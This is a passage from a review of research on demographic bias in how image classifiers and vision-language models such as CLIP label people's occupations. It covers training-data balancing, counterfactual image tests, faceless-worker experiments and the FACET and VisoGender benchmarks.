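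This result is compatible with the doctor and nurse experiment, where a better gender mix raised accuracy from 82% to 90%. Selvaraju and colleagues measured correct answers, while Wang and colleagues measured traces of gender in the scores, and a classifier can give more correct answers without much change in those traces. Selvaraju and colleagues also added the missing kinds of picture, whereas Wang and colleagues removed the surplus. For occupations, this probably means that more pictures of male nurses help, but that equal numbers do not guarantee that the classifier ignores gender.

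Balancing the combinations as well would be impractical. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang used 52 kinds of object from COCO, which form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 sets of three, many of which never occur. When they repeated pictures to balance the single labels, amplification across combinations fell only from 37.5 to 35.8 points in imSitu and from 14.5 to 14.0 in COCO.

Most of that amplification was in predicting gender from labels. The effect of gender on the labels, which matters more for occupations, averaged only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The average is low partly because there are many labels and a typical one applies to few pictures, so its rate can't change much. The effect was larger when the person took up more of the picture, with a correlation of 0.94. People often take up much of the picture in photographs of them at work, so Zhao and colleagues' averages may understate the effect for occupations.

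Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that removes information about gender from the classifier's internal numbers. A second network is trained to predict gender from these numbers, while the classifier is trained to do its own task and make that prediction fail. Amplification fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points in imSitu and from 9.9 to 4.6 in COCO, while a standard accuracy score fell by about 2 points and 1 point, respectively.

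### When a classifier amplifies a pattern

Real pictures of women and men differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of gender. Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by using inverted pictures as one group and ordinary pictures as the other. They randomly divided categories of objects into "positive" and "negative" and chose what share of each to invert. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. Because they assigned the groups at random, any effect on the labels must come from the correlation they created.

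The classifier did not amplify bias when group and label were uncorrelated. Balancing works here because the inversion is the only difference between the groups. But images of men and women also differ in hair, clothing, setting and company, and balancing the labels does not remove these differences.

Amplification was strongest early in training. The network quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern, while its accuracy on the exceptions started very low and rose slowly. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the network had to recognise inversion and the object served as the group, the network weakened the pattern at first. In both cases it learned the easier signal first. For people in scrubs, that signal would probably be gender.

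Small networks amplified the pattern, probably because they could learn only easy signals. Amplification was lower in mid-sized networks and rose again in the largest. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more pictures reduced amplification. Developers can therefore reduce it by adjusting ordinary training settings, but the settings that produced the least amplification were not quite the ones that gave the best accuracy.

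### From small classifiers to CLIP

These experiments show that a correlation in the training data can cause a classifier to use group membership, and that it may do so more than the data warrant. It is less clear whether the same mechanisms explain the behaviour of models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. CLIP has no fixed list of labels to balance. It also learns from far more pictures, which might reduce amplification, but Hall and colleagues note that developers may be unable to train fully on very large collections, and amplification was worst early in training.

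Research from 2025 mostly compares finished models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) examined 131 CLIP models, trained on 12 million to 5 billion image-text pairs, and found that the choice of training data predicts a model's bias. This agrees with the link that Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION-400M, though both findings are only correlations.

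Girrbach and colleagues also suggest that CLIP can learn associations indirectly. If "nurse" often appears in captions with another word that appears mostly with women, CLIP may link "nurse" with women more strongly than it would from the pictures of nurses alone. This resembles the example of children and cooking, and would make a caption collection just as hard to balance.

Some results do not fit the explanation that classifiers only learn which gender usually does each job. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP was much more accurate for male lawyers than for female ones, but recognised legal secretaries of both genders well. Under that explanation, CLIP should have done poorly on male legal secretaries. The paper attributes the pattern to the gender mix of CLIP's training data, but it compared the results with workforce figures, which may differ from that mix. Marin-Llobet and colleagues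 (2026) found a general lean towards "male", which does not fit the explanation either.

Developers often train a large model further on a smaller set of pictures for a particular purpose, and it is unclear how much of the original bias survives. *From Global to Local* (2025), which studies this question in CLIP, describes conflicting earlier findings. One study found that bias from the first stage of training had no effect on later tasks, while another found an effect only when the second set of pictures was small or biased. The doctor and nurse classifier's second set was biased and had just 500 pictures, so its errors could have come from either stage.

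A direct test would be to train two versions of CLIP on collections that differ only in the gender of the people shown in each occupation. Researchers could use the labels that Girrbach and colleagues produced for LAION-400M to help select these collections, but they would have to train both models from scratch.

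## Controlled tests of vision-language models

In a controlled test, the researcher decides how much evidence of a job an image contains and then varies the person's apparent gender, race or age. Ordinary photographs rarely allow such control. Anyone with access to the finished model can run these tests, whereas few researchers can afford to retrain a large model to see the effect of changing its training data. Some tests use faces with no sign of work, some put different people in the same workplace, and some hide the worker's gender.

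### Faces without a workplace

The earlier example of a smile that could suggest either "Engineer" or "Homemaker" came from *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*. The study used 420 cropped photographs of people over 20 from FairFace, a public collection of faces balanced by race, with 30 photographs for each combination of seven racial groups and two genders. The researchers told five open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters to choose one of 32 labels "despite the limited context". The labels included "Homemaker" and "Criminal" as well as ordinary jobs.

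The five models gave the labels "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" mostly to women, and to Indian women more than to women of any other group. They gave "Business Owner" and "Criminal" mostly to men, but "Criminal" appeared in only 8 of about 2,100 answers, too few to say much about which men received it.

When the researchers also asked the models for reasons, the skew weakened slightly for "Homemaker" and "Business Owner" but remained. "Criminal" answers fell from 8 to 5. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B justified "Criminal" for one man by linking his turban to criminal gangs, while LLaVA-1.5-13B cited a turban as a reason for "Homemaker". If the same item can support such different labels, the written reason may have little to do with how the model chose. A better test would be to edit out a turban or a smile and see whether the label changes.

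Some of these crops also show more than a face. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, chose "Homemaker" for someone in a pink shirt and hat.

Researchers test contrastive models by comparing vectors, because these models do not write answers. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025), Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues used a simpler version of the association score that Girrbach and colleagues calculated for LAION-400M. They subtracted a text's average similarity with female faces from its average similarity with male faces, without dividing by the standard deviation. If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.22 with male faces and 0.24 with female faces, its score would be −0.02, meaning that the model places the word closer to women.

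Any two groups of faces will differ slightly by chance, so Konavoor and colleagues shuffled their 220 faces into random groups and recalculated the scores. In four CLIP-style models, the scores for faces grouped by gender were on average 1.84 to 2.00 times as large as the shuffled ones, so gender affected the scores.

Their results for broad kinds of work are much less trustworthy. Five of the six confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates. The estimates also link technical work with women and domestic work with men, although in the same paper the texts most associated with men include "engineer" and "mechanic".

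Another approach is to find the faces that best match an occupation. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two of OpenCLIP, an open family of models trained on a LAION collection. They ranked FairFace pictures by their similarity to texts such as "Photo of a dentist" and examined the top 100 for each of 33 healthcare roles. On average, 96% of the top faces for "nurse" were women, and 68% of those for "surgeon" were men.

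Averages across the four models can hide large differences between them. Men made up 49% of the top faces for "dermatologist" on average, but 78%, 24%, 81% and 13% in the individual models. Results for race also varied, with Indian faces the largest group for 28 of the 33 roles in one OpenCLIP model and only 9 in the other. The paper's title suggests a stronger pattern than its results show, since Indian faces made up about a third of the top results for "surgeon", compared with one in seven if all groups had equal shares.

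Looking only at the top 100 also magnifies small differences. FairFace has 108,501 pictures, so the top 100 are the highest-scoring 0.1%. Suppose FairFace contained equal numbers of women and men, and that similarity to "nurse" followed a bell curve for each, with the women's average half a standard deviation higher. A randomly chosen woman would then score higher than a randomly chosen man only 64% of the time, but women would take about 85 of the top 100 places. A ranking like this suits a study of image search, where people see only the top results, but it is weaker evidence of how a classifier would label a typical face.

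### When there is no right answer

A face alone has no correct occupation label, so no label in these tests is an error in the usual sense. The instruction to choose one "despite the limited context" gives the models no acceptable way to decline. A person given the same instruction would also have to guess, and guessing "nurse" more often for women would improve the odds of being right. The tests therefore measure the label a model gives by default when it has no better information.

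Better evidence in a picture can override a strong default. In the scrubs example, a woman is 3.25 times as likely to be a nurse as a physician (52 to 16), and a man is a third as likely to be a nurse as a physician (8 to 24). If the picture also shows something 20 times as common among physicians as among nurses, perhaps a surgeon's headlamp, the odds of nurse to physician fall to about 1 to 6 for the woman and 1 to 60 for the man. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would label both of them physicians, though it would have labeled them differently without the headlamp.

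*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) addresses part of this objection by letting models decline to answer. The researchers collected 5,000 pictures of adults and removed any in which another model could recognise a job. They then asked 22 open models about personality traits, skills and 40 occupations, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure", and compared the average probability of "yes" for women and for men. Some models reproduced the gender imbalances of the real workforce. The option to decline did not help much, because the models chose "unsure" for only 9% to 31% of the questions, depending on the model family.

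The researchers called a model biased on an occupation if the difference between women and men was statistically significant. With hundreds of pictures of each gender, even a small difference can be significant, so the number of biased occupations shows how widespread the differences are, not how large. The same models correctly labelled 86% to 93% of photographs from a separate collection showing 11 occupations, so they can evidently use clothing and setting when these are visible.

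The objection is weaker for contrastive models because people normally use them to choose from a given list of labels. If the list contains only occupations, the model assigns one even to a passport photograph. Researchers can also compare how a model labels different groups without knowing the correct label for each face. Face tests are therefore good evidence that a model links gender with an occupation, but they are a poor measure of how often it mislabels photographs of people at work.

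### A dentist in two versions

A counterfactual pair restores the workplace and changes only the worker. Real photographs like this hardly exist, so researchers generate them. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, built 34,581 pairs of questions covering 177 occupations. Each question offers two similar occupations, one mostly male and one mostly female in US labour statistics. For dentists and dental hygienists, the test works as follows:

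1. ChatGPT writes five descriptions of a male dentist and five of a female dentist. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL makes 20 pictures from each description.
2. An editing program changes the person's gender, following an instruction such as "turn her into a male", and keeps much of the rest of the picture.
3. Filters remove pictures that do not show exactly one person, and pairs in which CLIP does not recognise the intended gender in both versions.
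4. The model under test sees each version, with a question about the person's occupation and the options "dentist" and "dental hygienist". The researchers record the probability of the correct answer.
5. They do the same with pictures of dental hygienists and combine the results.

The bias for the pair of occupations is

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(d_M - d_F) - (h_M - h_F)\big]$$

where $d_M$ is the average probability of "dentist" for pictures of dentists who look male, $d_F$ is the same for those who look female, and $h_M$ and $h_F$ are the probabilities of "dental hygienist" for pictures of hygienists. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 85% for the male dentists, 50% for the female dentists, 40% for the male hygienists and 65% for the female hygienists. Then $B$ is half of 35 + 25, or 30 points. A model that treats both versions alike scores zero, even if its labels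 are wrong.

The widest gap that Xiao and colleagues list is 37.3 points, between dentists and dental hygienists in InternLM-XComposer2. The gap was 34.0 points between chief executives and executive secretaries in another model, and 30.6 between surgeons and surgical technologists. These figures come from a version of the test in which the question also names the person's gender, so the wording may explain part of each gap. The average gap across all 15 open models and all versions of the test was only 3.1 points.

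That average includes several models that could barely do the task. The next table gives results for seven of the models when only the picture changed and the question said "person":

| Model | Correct answers | Average bias | Change in accuracy when the options swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 50% | 0.2 points | 73 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% | 1.6 points | 96 points |
| RLHF-V | 71% | 10.5 points | 19 points |
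| Qwen-VL | 74% | 4.5 points | 24 points |
| InstructBLIP | 78% | 3.2 points | 14 points |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 78% | 5.8 points | 9 points |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 78% | 7.2 points | 8 points |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy changed by 96 points when the options swapped places, so it must have been choosing almost entirely by position. A model that doesn't use the picture cannot treat women and men in it differently, so LLaVA's low bias is not evidence of fairness. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. The table shows only that a model must be able to do the task before it can show any bias. InstructBLIP was about as accurate as InternLM-XComposer2 but had less than half the bias.

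Xiao and colleagues also tested CLIP, which several of these models use to process pictures. CLIP was correct 79% of the time. Its bias, measured by changes in the chosen answer, was 9.1 points, more than that of most of the models that contain it. Across occupations, the biases of CLIP and the related model EVA correlated only weakly with those of the larger models (0.26 on average), but that average includes models that mostly chose answers by position. The correlations were 0.52 for InternLM-XComposer2 and 0.44 for InstructBLIP, so some of the bias probably carries over from the part that processes pictures.

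To limit costs, the researchers tested GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro on only ten pairs of occupations. Gemini-Pro's bias was nearly three times GPT-4o's. The ten pairs were among those on which the open models had done worst, so the results do not show how either model handled typical occupations. Both models are also now old.

The people in these pictures are generated and have no real occupation, so the "correct" answer is the word in the prompt, and accuracy means agreement with the way Stable Diffusion draws dentists. The editing may also change more than gender. If the program replaces a white coat with pastel scrubs when it turns a man into a woman, a model could switch its answer to "dental hygienist" because of the scrubs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their generated pictures may contain hidden biases.

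### Doctor or nurse?

One way to reduce this problem is to make fewer pictures and check them by eye. For *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used the image generator Midjourney to create four versions of each of 50 scenes, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. In 20 of the scenes, including one of a person in scrubs, the person could plausibly have either of two jobs. The researchers checked that the four versions matched, apart from small differences they thought a human viewer would consider irrelevant.

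Researchers asked four models from 2023 questions such as whether the person in a picture was a doctor or a nurse, and told them to choose only one. An answer scored 1 if it named the job held mostly by men, −1 if it named the job held mostly by women, and 0 otherwise. All four models had a significantly higher average score for pictures of men. The models tended to label men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. They also tended to label a man with a headset a system administrator and a woman with one a receptionist. Because the test used only 20 scenes, the overall difference is more reliable than the result for any one job.

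Fraser and Kiritchenko specify how an unbiased model would behave, which helps answer the forced-choice objection. If the scene does not settle the question, the model can decline to answer or answer at random. If something in the scene favours one job, the model can choose that job, provided it does so equally often for all four people. A model that called everybody in scrubs a nurse would meet this standard, as it would meet the standard of equal error rates.

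The same team also tested for racial bias. Three of the four models were more likely to give white people high-status labels, though the difference was significant for only two. When the models had to choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation of a scene, such as a burglar or a homeowner at a window, the researchers found no significant difference between Black and white people. However, in longer descriptions of a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime or prison and none did so for the white woman, a difference that a test recording only the chosen label would miss.

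### Twelve construction workers

Comparing pictures in pairs can miss biases that affect only certain combinations of race and gender, so Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated sets of 12 matching pictures for *SocialCounterfactuals*, one for each combination of six races and two genders. Other sets varied age, body type or tattoos. To keep the background similar, they made the image generator reuse parts of its calculations from one version to the next. They generated about 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832. In a sample of the race and gender sets, 97.5% of the pictures matched their descriptions.

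The researchers then searched these pictures with six contrastive models, using neutral texts such as "A construction worker", and examined the top 12 results. Their measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the most overrepresented group's share divided by the share it would have if all groups appeared equally. If four of the 12 results showed Indian women, for example, their share would be four times the equal share, and MaxSkew would be 1.39. All six models produced skewed results, and CLIP and Meta's FLAVA were the least skewed overall.

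These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison with chance. If a model picked 12 pictures at random, some group would still account for three or more of them about two-thirds of the time, which gives a MaxSkew of at least 1.10. The measure is still useful for ranking the models, but a high score for one occupation is not good evidence of bias.

*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) later tested five open generative models on the same pictures, and GPT-4o on a smaller number of them. When asked to rate the worker's job performance from 1 to 10, the models gave obese people lower ratings, while race and gender made little difference in most cases. When the models described a person in five keywords, they used the fewest words related to competence for obese and old people. Tests that vary only gender and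 race would not detect either pattern.

GPT-4o refused to give keywords for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. Refusals are themselves a disparity if they depend on who is in the picture, even though refusing can seem neutral when the picture doesn't contain the answer.

Counterfactual tests assume that one can change a person's gender and nothing else, and Howard, Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has critics. Matched pairs of images remove the differences in clothing, pose and setting found in real photographs, so they can show that apparent gender alone changes a label. However, they may understate the gap in how models label real women and men in the same job.

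### Robots and faceless workers

Sathe, Jain and Sitaram (2024), in *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, removed gender from the images by replacing the worker with a humanoid robot. They generated 1,016 scenes of robots doing work such as decorating a cake, and asked models for the subject's gender. This tests whether models infer gender from the job. It also avoids the forced-choice objection, because the options included "no preference", which is the right answer for a robot.

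They scored the answers with a measure called neutrality:

$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{\min(m, f) + n}{\max(m, f) + N}$$

Here $m$, $f$ and $n$ are the numbers of "male", "female" and "no preference" answers, and $N$ is the total. A model that always answers "no preference" scores 1, and a model that always answers "male" scores 0. A model that splits its answers evenly between "male" and "female" scores a third, because it is still guessing a gender each time.

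When the question gave only the job name, GPT-4V scored 0.92 and Gemini Pro Vision 0.94, while the open models LLaVA and ViP-LLaVA scored 0.24 and 0.11. LLaVA mostly answered "male", but ViP-LLaVA leaned towards "female", so not all models default to male.

The researchers also disguised the question by asking the model to act as a casting director and choose between Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie for the part. When the model had a full description of the scene, the disguise lowered Gemini's score from 0.89 to 0.71 and left GPT-4V's at about 0.93. When the model had only the job name, Gemini's score stayed high. A disguised question can therefore reveal a default that a direct question misses, but not reliably.

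A worker whose face is hidden is a more realistic case than a robot. The four open models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested leaned towards "male" when forced to guess the gender of such workers. Their results for individual occupations are stranger than a simple stereotype would predict:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Female" guesses, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
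| Pilot | 7% | 12–42% |
| Chef | 26% | 0% |
| Scientist | 49% | 2–12% |
| Waiter | 70% | 0–2% |
| Maid or cleaner | 86% | 2% |
| Nurse | 87% | 42–67% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 3–12% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 3–28% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 27–60% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 60–88% |

Every model predicted "female" at least as often for pilots as for hairdressers, although women are 7% of pilots and 92% of hairdressers. Neither workforce figures nor ordinary stereotypes explain this. The models may generally default to "male", with a few occupations, such as makeup artist, partly overriding that default. Or the pictures of hairdressers may contain hints of a male body that the human checker missed.

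When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to explain a guess about a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the occupation is not specific to a gender, and then guessed "male". The stated reason doesn't support any guess, so, as with the turban, the explanation is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations in the vectors that the models compute for each patch of a picture. Each vector changes as it passes through a few dozen layers. The researchers converted the vectors at each layer into a form that they could compare with the vectors of words. For each patch, they found the 20 nearest words on a list of gendered words such as "father" and "wife". They counted each female word as 1 and each male word as −1, and averaged the 20 values. A patch with 14 female words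 and 6 male words would score 0.4. The picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

Several checks suggest that this score measures gender. It was close to zero for pictures without people. In matching kitchen scenes, it shifted towards "male" in the area where the researchers inserted a man and towards "female" where they inserted a woman. When they shuffled the genders of the words on the list, the signal fell by 98%.

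For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male throughout the network. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female throughout, although it weakened near the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply in the last ones, and the models mostly guessed "male". The researchers found no occupation with a male-leaning score and mostly "female" guesses.

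The researchers describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses female associations. They also found a milder form of the pattern in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so later training probably strengthened the pattern rather than creating it.

Other experiments show that the associations in the middle layers affect the answers. When the researchers removed a "gender direction" from the patch vectors at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, the share of nurses it labelled "female" fell from 65% to 30%. When they added a "female" direction at the middle layers, the share of "female" guesses for three occupations usually labelled "male" rose from about 22% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

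It is less certain that the late layers act as a filter. The model produces its answer at the end of the question, and it can draw on the patches at any layer before that. If it has already taken the relevant information by the middle layers, later changes in the patches would not affect the answer. This would explain why the same addition had no effect at the late layers. However, the vectors there are several times longer, so the addition was also a relatively smaller change.

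The difference between internal associations and written answers could matter for image search, since some search systems use a model's vectors directly. In a preliminary test, the vectors for images of faceless florists and preschool teachers were closest to those for pictures of women about 70% to 80% of the time, even though the models' written answers tended to be "male". But the comparison pictures showed women indoors in service settings and men outdoors doing physical work, so the matches may reflect the scene instead of gender.

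### Pink scrubs

Clothing colour also changed the internal score. Marin-Llobet and colleagues altered only the colour of the hat or scrubs in images of faceless construction workers and nurses. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the construction workers' male score, and pink scrubs more than doubled the nurses' female score compared with blue ones.

This complicates occupation labelling because colour can be real evidence of a job, as it was for the patients who told doctors from nurses by their uniforms. If a hospital gave pink scrubs to one profession, a model might treat them as a sign of gender, and then use gender to guess the job. The experiment did not test whether gender affects the model's guess, because it measured the internal score and not the label.

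### Generated pictures and small models

Almost all the counterfactual and faceless pictures in these tests came from image generators, which have their own gender defaults. When Sathe and colleagues prompted three generators for pictures of a human doing various jobs, without mentioning gender, all three produced mostly men. Stable Diffusion XL produced 1,001 men and 12 women. A generator that usually draws men might give a faceless hairdresser a man's shoulders or hands, and a model that labeled the picture "male" would then be correct.

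Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated their pictures with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. They also repeated part of the study with real photographs of construction workers and nurses. The internal scores changed across the layers in a pattern similar to that for the generated pictures, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.64, but each group had only 10 photographs, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. The "nurse" photographs also included doctors. This check did not include hairdressers and babysitters, whose results most need an explanation.

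Results from small open models also may not apply to large commercial ones. The four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested are small, and most models in the face tests are about that size or smaller. In the robot test, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision were far more neutral than the open models of their time.

Researchers could settle whether the pictures or the models account for the "male" guesses by showing people the same pictures and asking for the same forced guess. If most people also took the faceless hairdressers for men, the pictures would explain the result. If people guessed "female" and the models still guessed "male", the tendency to guess "male" would come from the models.

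## Benchmarks built from labelled photographs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test pictures with agreed answers and an agreed way of scoring, which lets researchers compare models. The benchmarks in this section use photographs of real people, whereas most of the pictures in the controlled tests came from image generators and showed people who had no real jobs. The benchmarks' designers had to decide which roles to include, where to find the pictures, who says what each person does, how to record gender and skin tone, and which score to calculate.

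### Fifty-two kinds of person

FACET, which Meta published in 2023, has become a common test of occupation labels. It contains 31,702 pictures and 49,551 labelled people. To choose the roles, Gustafson and colleagues started with the kinds of person in WordNet and removed those that earlier reviews had flagged as offensive, which left 1,239. They kept only categories that ImageNet also contains, and dropped any with fewer than 500 pictures there, so that researchers could test classifiers trained on ImageNet without retraining them. They also dropped very specific categories, which is why the list has "doctor" but not "surgeon". After they narrowed the rest to jobs, sports, arts and leisure, 52 classes remained.

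Imageability scores were considered but rejected, partly because of categories such as "mother". The final list has waiters and bartenders but no chefs, and it includes several roles that are not jobs, such as patient, student and backpacker.

The pictures came from a collection that Meta had used to train a program for outlining objects. The researchers searched the captions and tags of about 6 million pictures for words related to each class, such as "flute" for a flutist. They did not use a classifier to find candidates, because its biases would have affected which pictures entered the test. Annotators then rejected about 80% of the candidates. Searching captions still favours people whose role was clear to whoever wrote the caption. A nurse whose picture was captioned only "a woman at a desk" would probably never become a candidate.

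The search found very different numbers of women and men:

| Class | Looks more stereotypically male | Looks more stereotypically female |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 322 | 535 |
| Doctor | 361 | 313 |
| Teacher | 116 | 76 |
| Hairdresser | 342 | 85 |
| Firefighter | 674 | 34 |
| Electrician | 415 | 7 |
| Carpenter | 230 | 7 |

The hairdresser count is surprising because most hairdressers in the United States are women. The counts do not bias a comparison of recall, which is calculated separately for each group, but small groups make the comparison unreliable. Gustafson and colleagues therefore report a gap only if both groups have at least 50 pictures. This sensible rule excludes firefighters, electricians and carpenters. A classifier might do especially badly on women in these jobs, but FACET has too few pictures of them to find out.

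### Who says that someone is a nurse

Annotators in six countries (the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan) labelled the pictures, though an appendix to the paper also lists Spain. Before starting, they had to match the researchers' labels on a set of practice pictures. They then drew a box around each person who seemed to belong to one of the 52 classes and chose a main class. They could add a second class for someone who fitted two, such as a guitarist who was also singing or a person in scrubs.

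Three annotators later checked each label while recording skin tone, and if any of them disagreed, the picture went back for relabelling. Requiring all three to agree removes careless mistakes, but it also favours people who look typical of their occupation or role, as the earlier example of onlookers voting showed.

The second class is a reasonable way to record doubt, but it can hide a stereotype. When a person has two classes, Gustafson and colleagues count either one as correct. Suppose 50 women and 50 men in identical scrubs all have the labels "doctor" and "nurse", and a model labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor. The model will score 100% for both groups, so the measured disparity will be zero even though it followed the stereotype every time. To catch this, a researcher would have to compare how often women and men receive each label, as Fraser and Kiritchenko did with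 their matched pictures.

### Recording gender, age and skin tone

FACET's annotators recorded whether each person had more stereotypically male attributes (67% of people), more stereotypically female attributes (21%), or attributes outside the gender binary (only 95 people). They could not tell for 11% of people overall and 23% of nurses, perhaps because many of the pictures of nurses date from the Covid pandemic and show people in masks and protective clothing.

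Skin tone is harder to record because lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph. FACET's annotators used the Monk Skin Tone Scale, which has ten shades. Three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring shades for every person, and the published data contain all their answers. The age groups are under 25, 25 to 65, and over 65. FACET has no labels for race, which Gustafson and colleagues do not think a picture shows.

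An earlier collection, More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP, 2021), records less about each person. It covers 454,000 people in 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a large public collection, and gives each person's perceived gender presentation and age group but not skin tone. Its labels for people's activities and roles are incomplete, so someone without a "nurse" label may still be a nurse. Researchers can use MIAP to test whether a program finds women and men in pictures equally well, but it is of little use for testing occupation labels.

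Both collections record perceived gender presentation. This is arguably the right thing to record for testing whether apparent gender changes an occupation label, because the model has only the person's appearance to go on. It is unsuitable for testing whether a model misgenders people, since the annotators may have made the same mistake.

### What recall leaves out

FACET's score is the difference in recall described earlier, written so that it applies to any two groups:

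$$\text{disparity} = \text{recall}\big(f(l_1, I^C_{l_1}, C)\big) - \text{recall}\big(f(l_2, I^C_{l_2}, C)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $C$ is a class such as "teacher", $l_1$ and $l_2$ are two groups, such as younger and older people, and $I^C_{l_1}$ is the set of pictures of younger teachers. A disparity of zero means the model recognises teachers in both groups equally often. One sentence in the paper puts the dividing line at 1 instead of 0, which is a slip, because a disparity of 1 would mean the model recognised every teacher in one group and none in the other.

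To avoid confusion about which person a label refers to, Gustafson and colleagues tested classifiers only on the 21,000 or so pictures with one labelled person. These are the largest gender gaps they found in a 2021 version of CLIP:

| Higher recall for people who look male | Gap | Higher recall for people who look female | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 16.4 points | Dancer | 21.7 points |
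| Craftsman | 13.6 points | Retailer | 17.0 points |
| Labourer | 10.3 points | Reporter | 16.0 points |
| Skateboarder | 8.8 points | Nurse | 12.9 points |
| Person praying | 8.8 points | Student | 12.8 points |

Some of these gaps, such as those for nurses and labourers, match familiar stereotypes. The gap for reporters is harder to explain. CLIP also recognised female hairdressers 5.2 points more often than male ones, even though most of the hairdressers in the pictures were men.

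Doctors do not appear in the paper's lists of the ten largest gaps in each direction. This suggests that CLIP's recall was at most 1.4 points higher for male doctors than for female ones, which is surprising given how often other tests find that models mislabel women doctors as nurses. The rule about second classes may partly explain this. If a woman in scrubs is labelled both "doctor" and "nurse", "nurse" counts as a correct answer for her.

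Recall also doesn't measure how often a model gives a label to people who should not have it. A model that labels women "nurse" too readily will have high recall for women nurses, which looks like a strength. Gustafson and colleagues chose recall because some of their tests involve finding people in pictures, and when a model detects a person who isn't there, the error can't be assigned to a gender or age group. They did check for false labels in the classification tests, and found that CLIP wrongly labelled women "retailer" more often than men, by 3.8 points, so its high recall for female retailers comes partly from overusing the label for women.

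Later researchers have used other scores to test classifiers on the same pictures. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) compares how often a model gives each label to the two groups, whether or not the label is correct, and averages the difference over all the labels. A classifier that made no mistakes would still look biased on this score. Nurses make up about 5% of the people in FACET who look female and 1% of those who look male, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 4 percentage points for "nurse".

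### Women doctors in a larger CLIP model

The most detailed recent results on FACET's doctors and nurses come from Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They tested a larger open version of CLIP from 2022, trained on about 2 billion captioned pictures. They left out ten classes, including patient and student, that attracted too many of the model's answers. With the other 42, the model was right 64.3% of the time:

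| Class according to FACET | Label from the model | People who look male | People who look female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 44.9% | 83.1% |
| Nurse | Doctor | 20.1% | 3.1% |
| Doctor | Doctor | 37.2% | 13.4% |
| Doctor | Nurse | 39.4% | 78.2% |

The gap in recall for nurses is 38.2 points, about three times the gap in the smaller model, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the label lists and classification methods differed. The lower half of the table shows why a test should never report nurses alone. The model labelled 83.1% of the women nurses correctly largely because it labelled most women in medicine "nurse", including 78.2% of the women doctors. It also labelled slightly more of the male doctors "nurse" than "doctor", so it overused "nurse" for everyone, though much more for women.

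Gender gaps were statistically significant in 19 of the 42 classes, and age gaps in 7. One of the age gaps also concerns nurses. The model labelled 28.6% of older nurses "doctor", compared with 4.3% of younger ones, as if age were a sign of seniority.

Another age gap arises mostly because FACET has separate classes for "seller" and "retailer". The model recognised 82.8% of older sellers but only 66.9% of younger ones. It labelled 23.2% of younger sellers "retailer", compared with 2.6% of older ones, a difference larger than the gap in recall. The model may well associate market stalls with older people and shops with younger people, but calling a seller a retailer is hardly a mistake.

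The FACET results for generative models are less informative about particular jobs. *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025) selects the 12 occupations with the largest gaps for each model, and its gender lists include nurse, dancer and electrician. The figure for electricians rests on at most seven women, since FACET has no more. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, which includes models as recent as InternVL3.5 (2025), uses 500 pictures per model in its main tests. If these were spread evenly over FACET's classes, each class would have about ten. The full set may be enough to study how gender affects a model's answers in general, but ten pictures per class are too few to show which occupations have gaps.

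### The doctor and her patient

VisoGender (2023) tests whether a model can match a pronoun to the right person. For each of 23 occupations, Hall and colleagues collected ten pictures of someone alone with a typical object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and twenty of someone with a second person, such as a doctor with a patient. The 690 pictures have equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The researchers themselves found the pictures, using Google Image Search and photo libraries such as Pexels, and labelled the gender of everyone in them.

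The main test works as follows:

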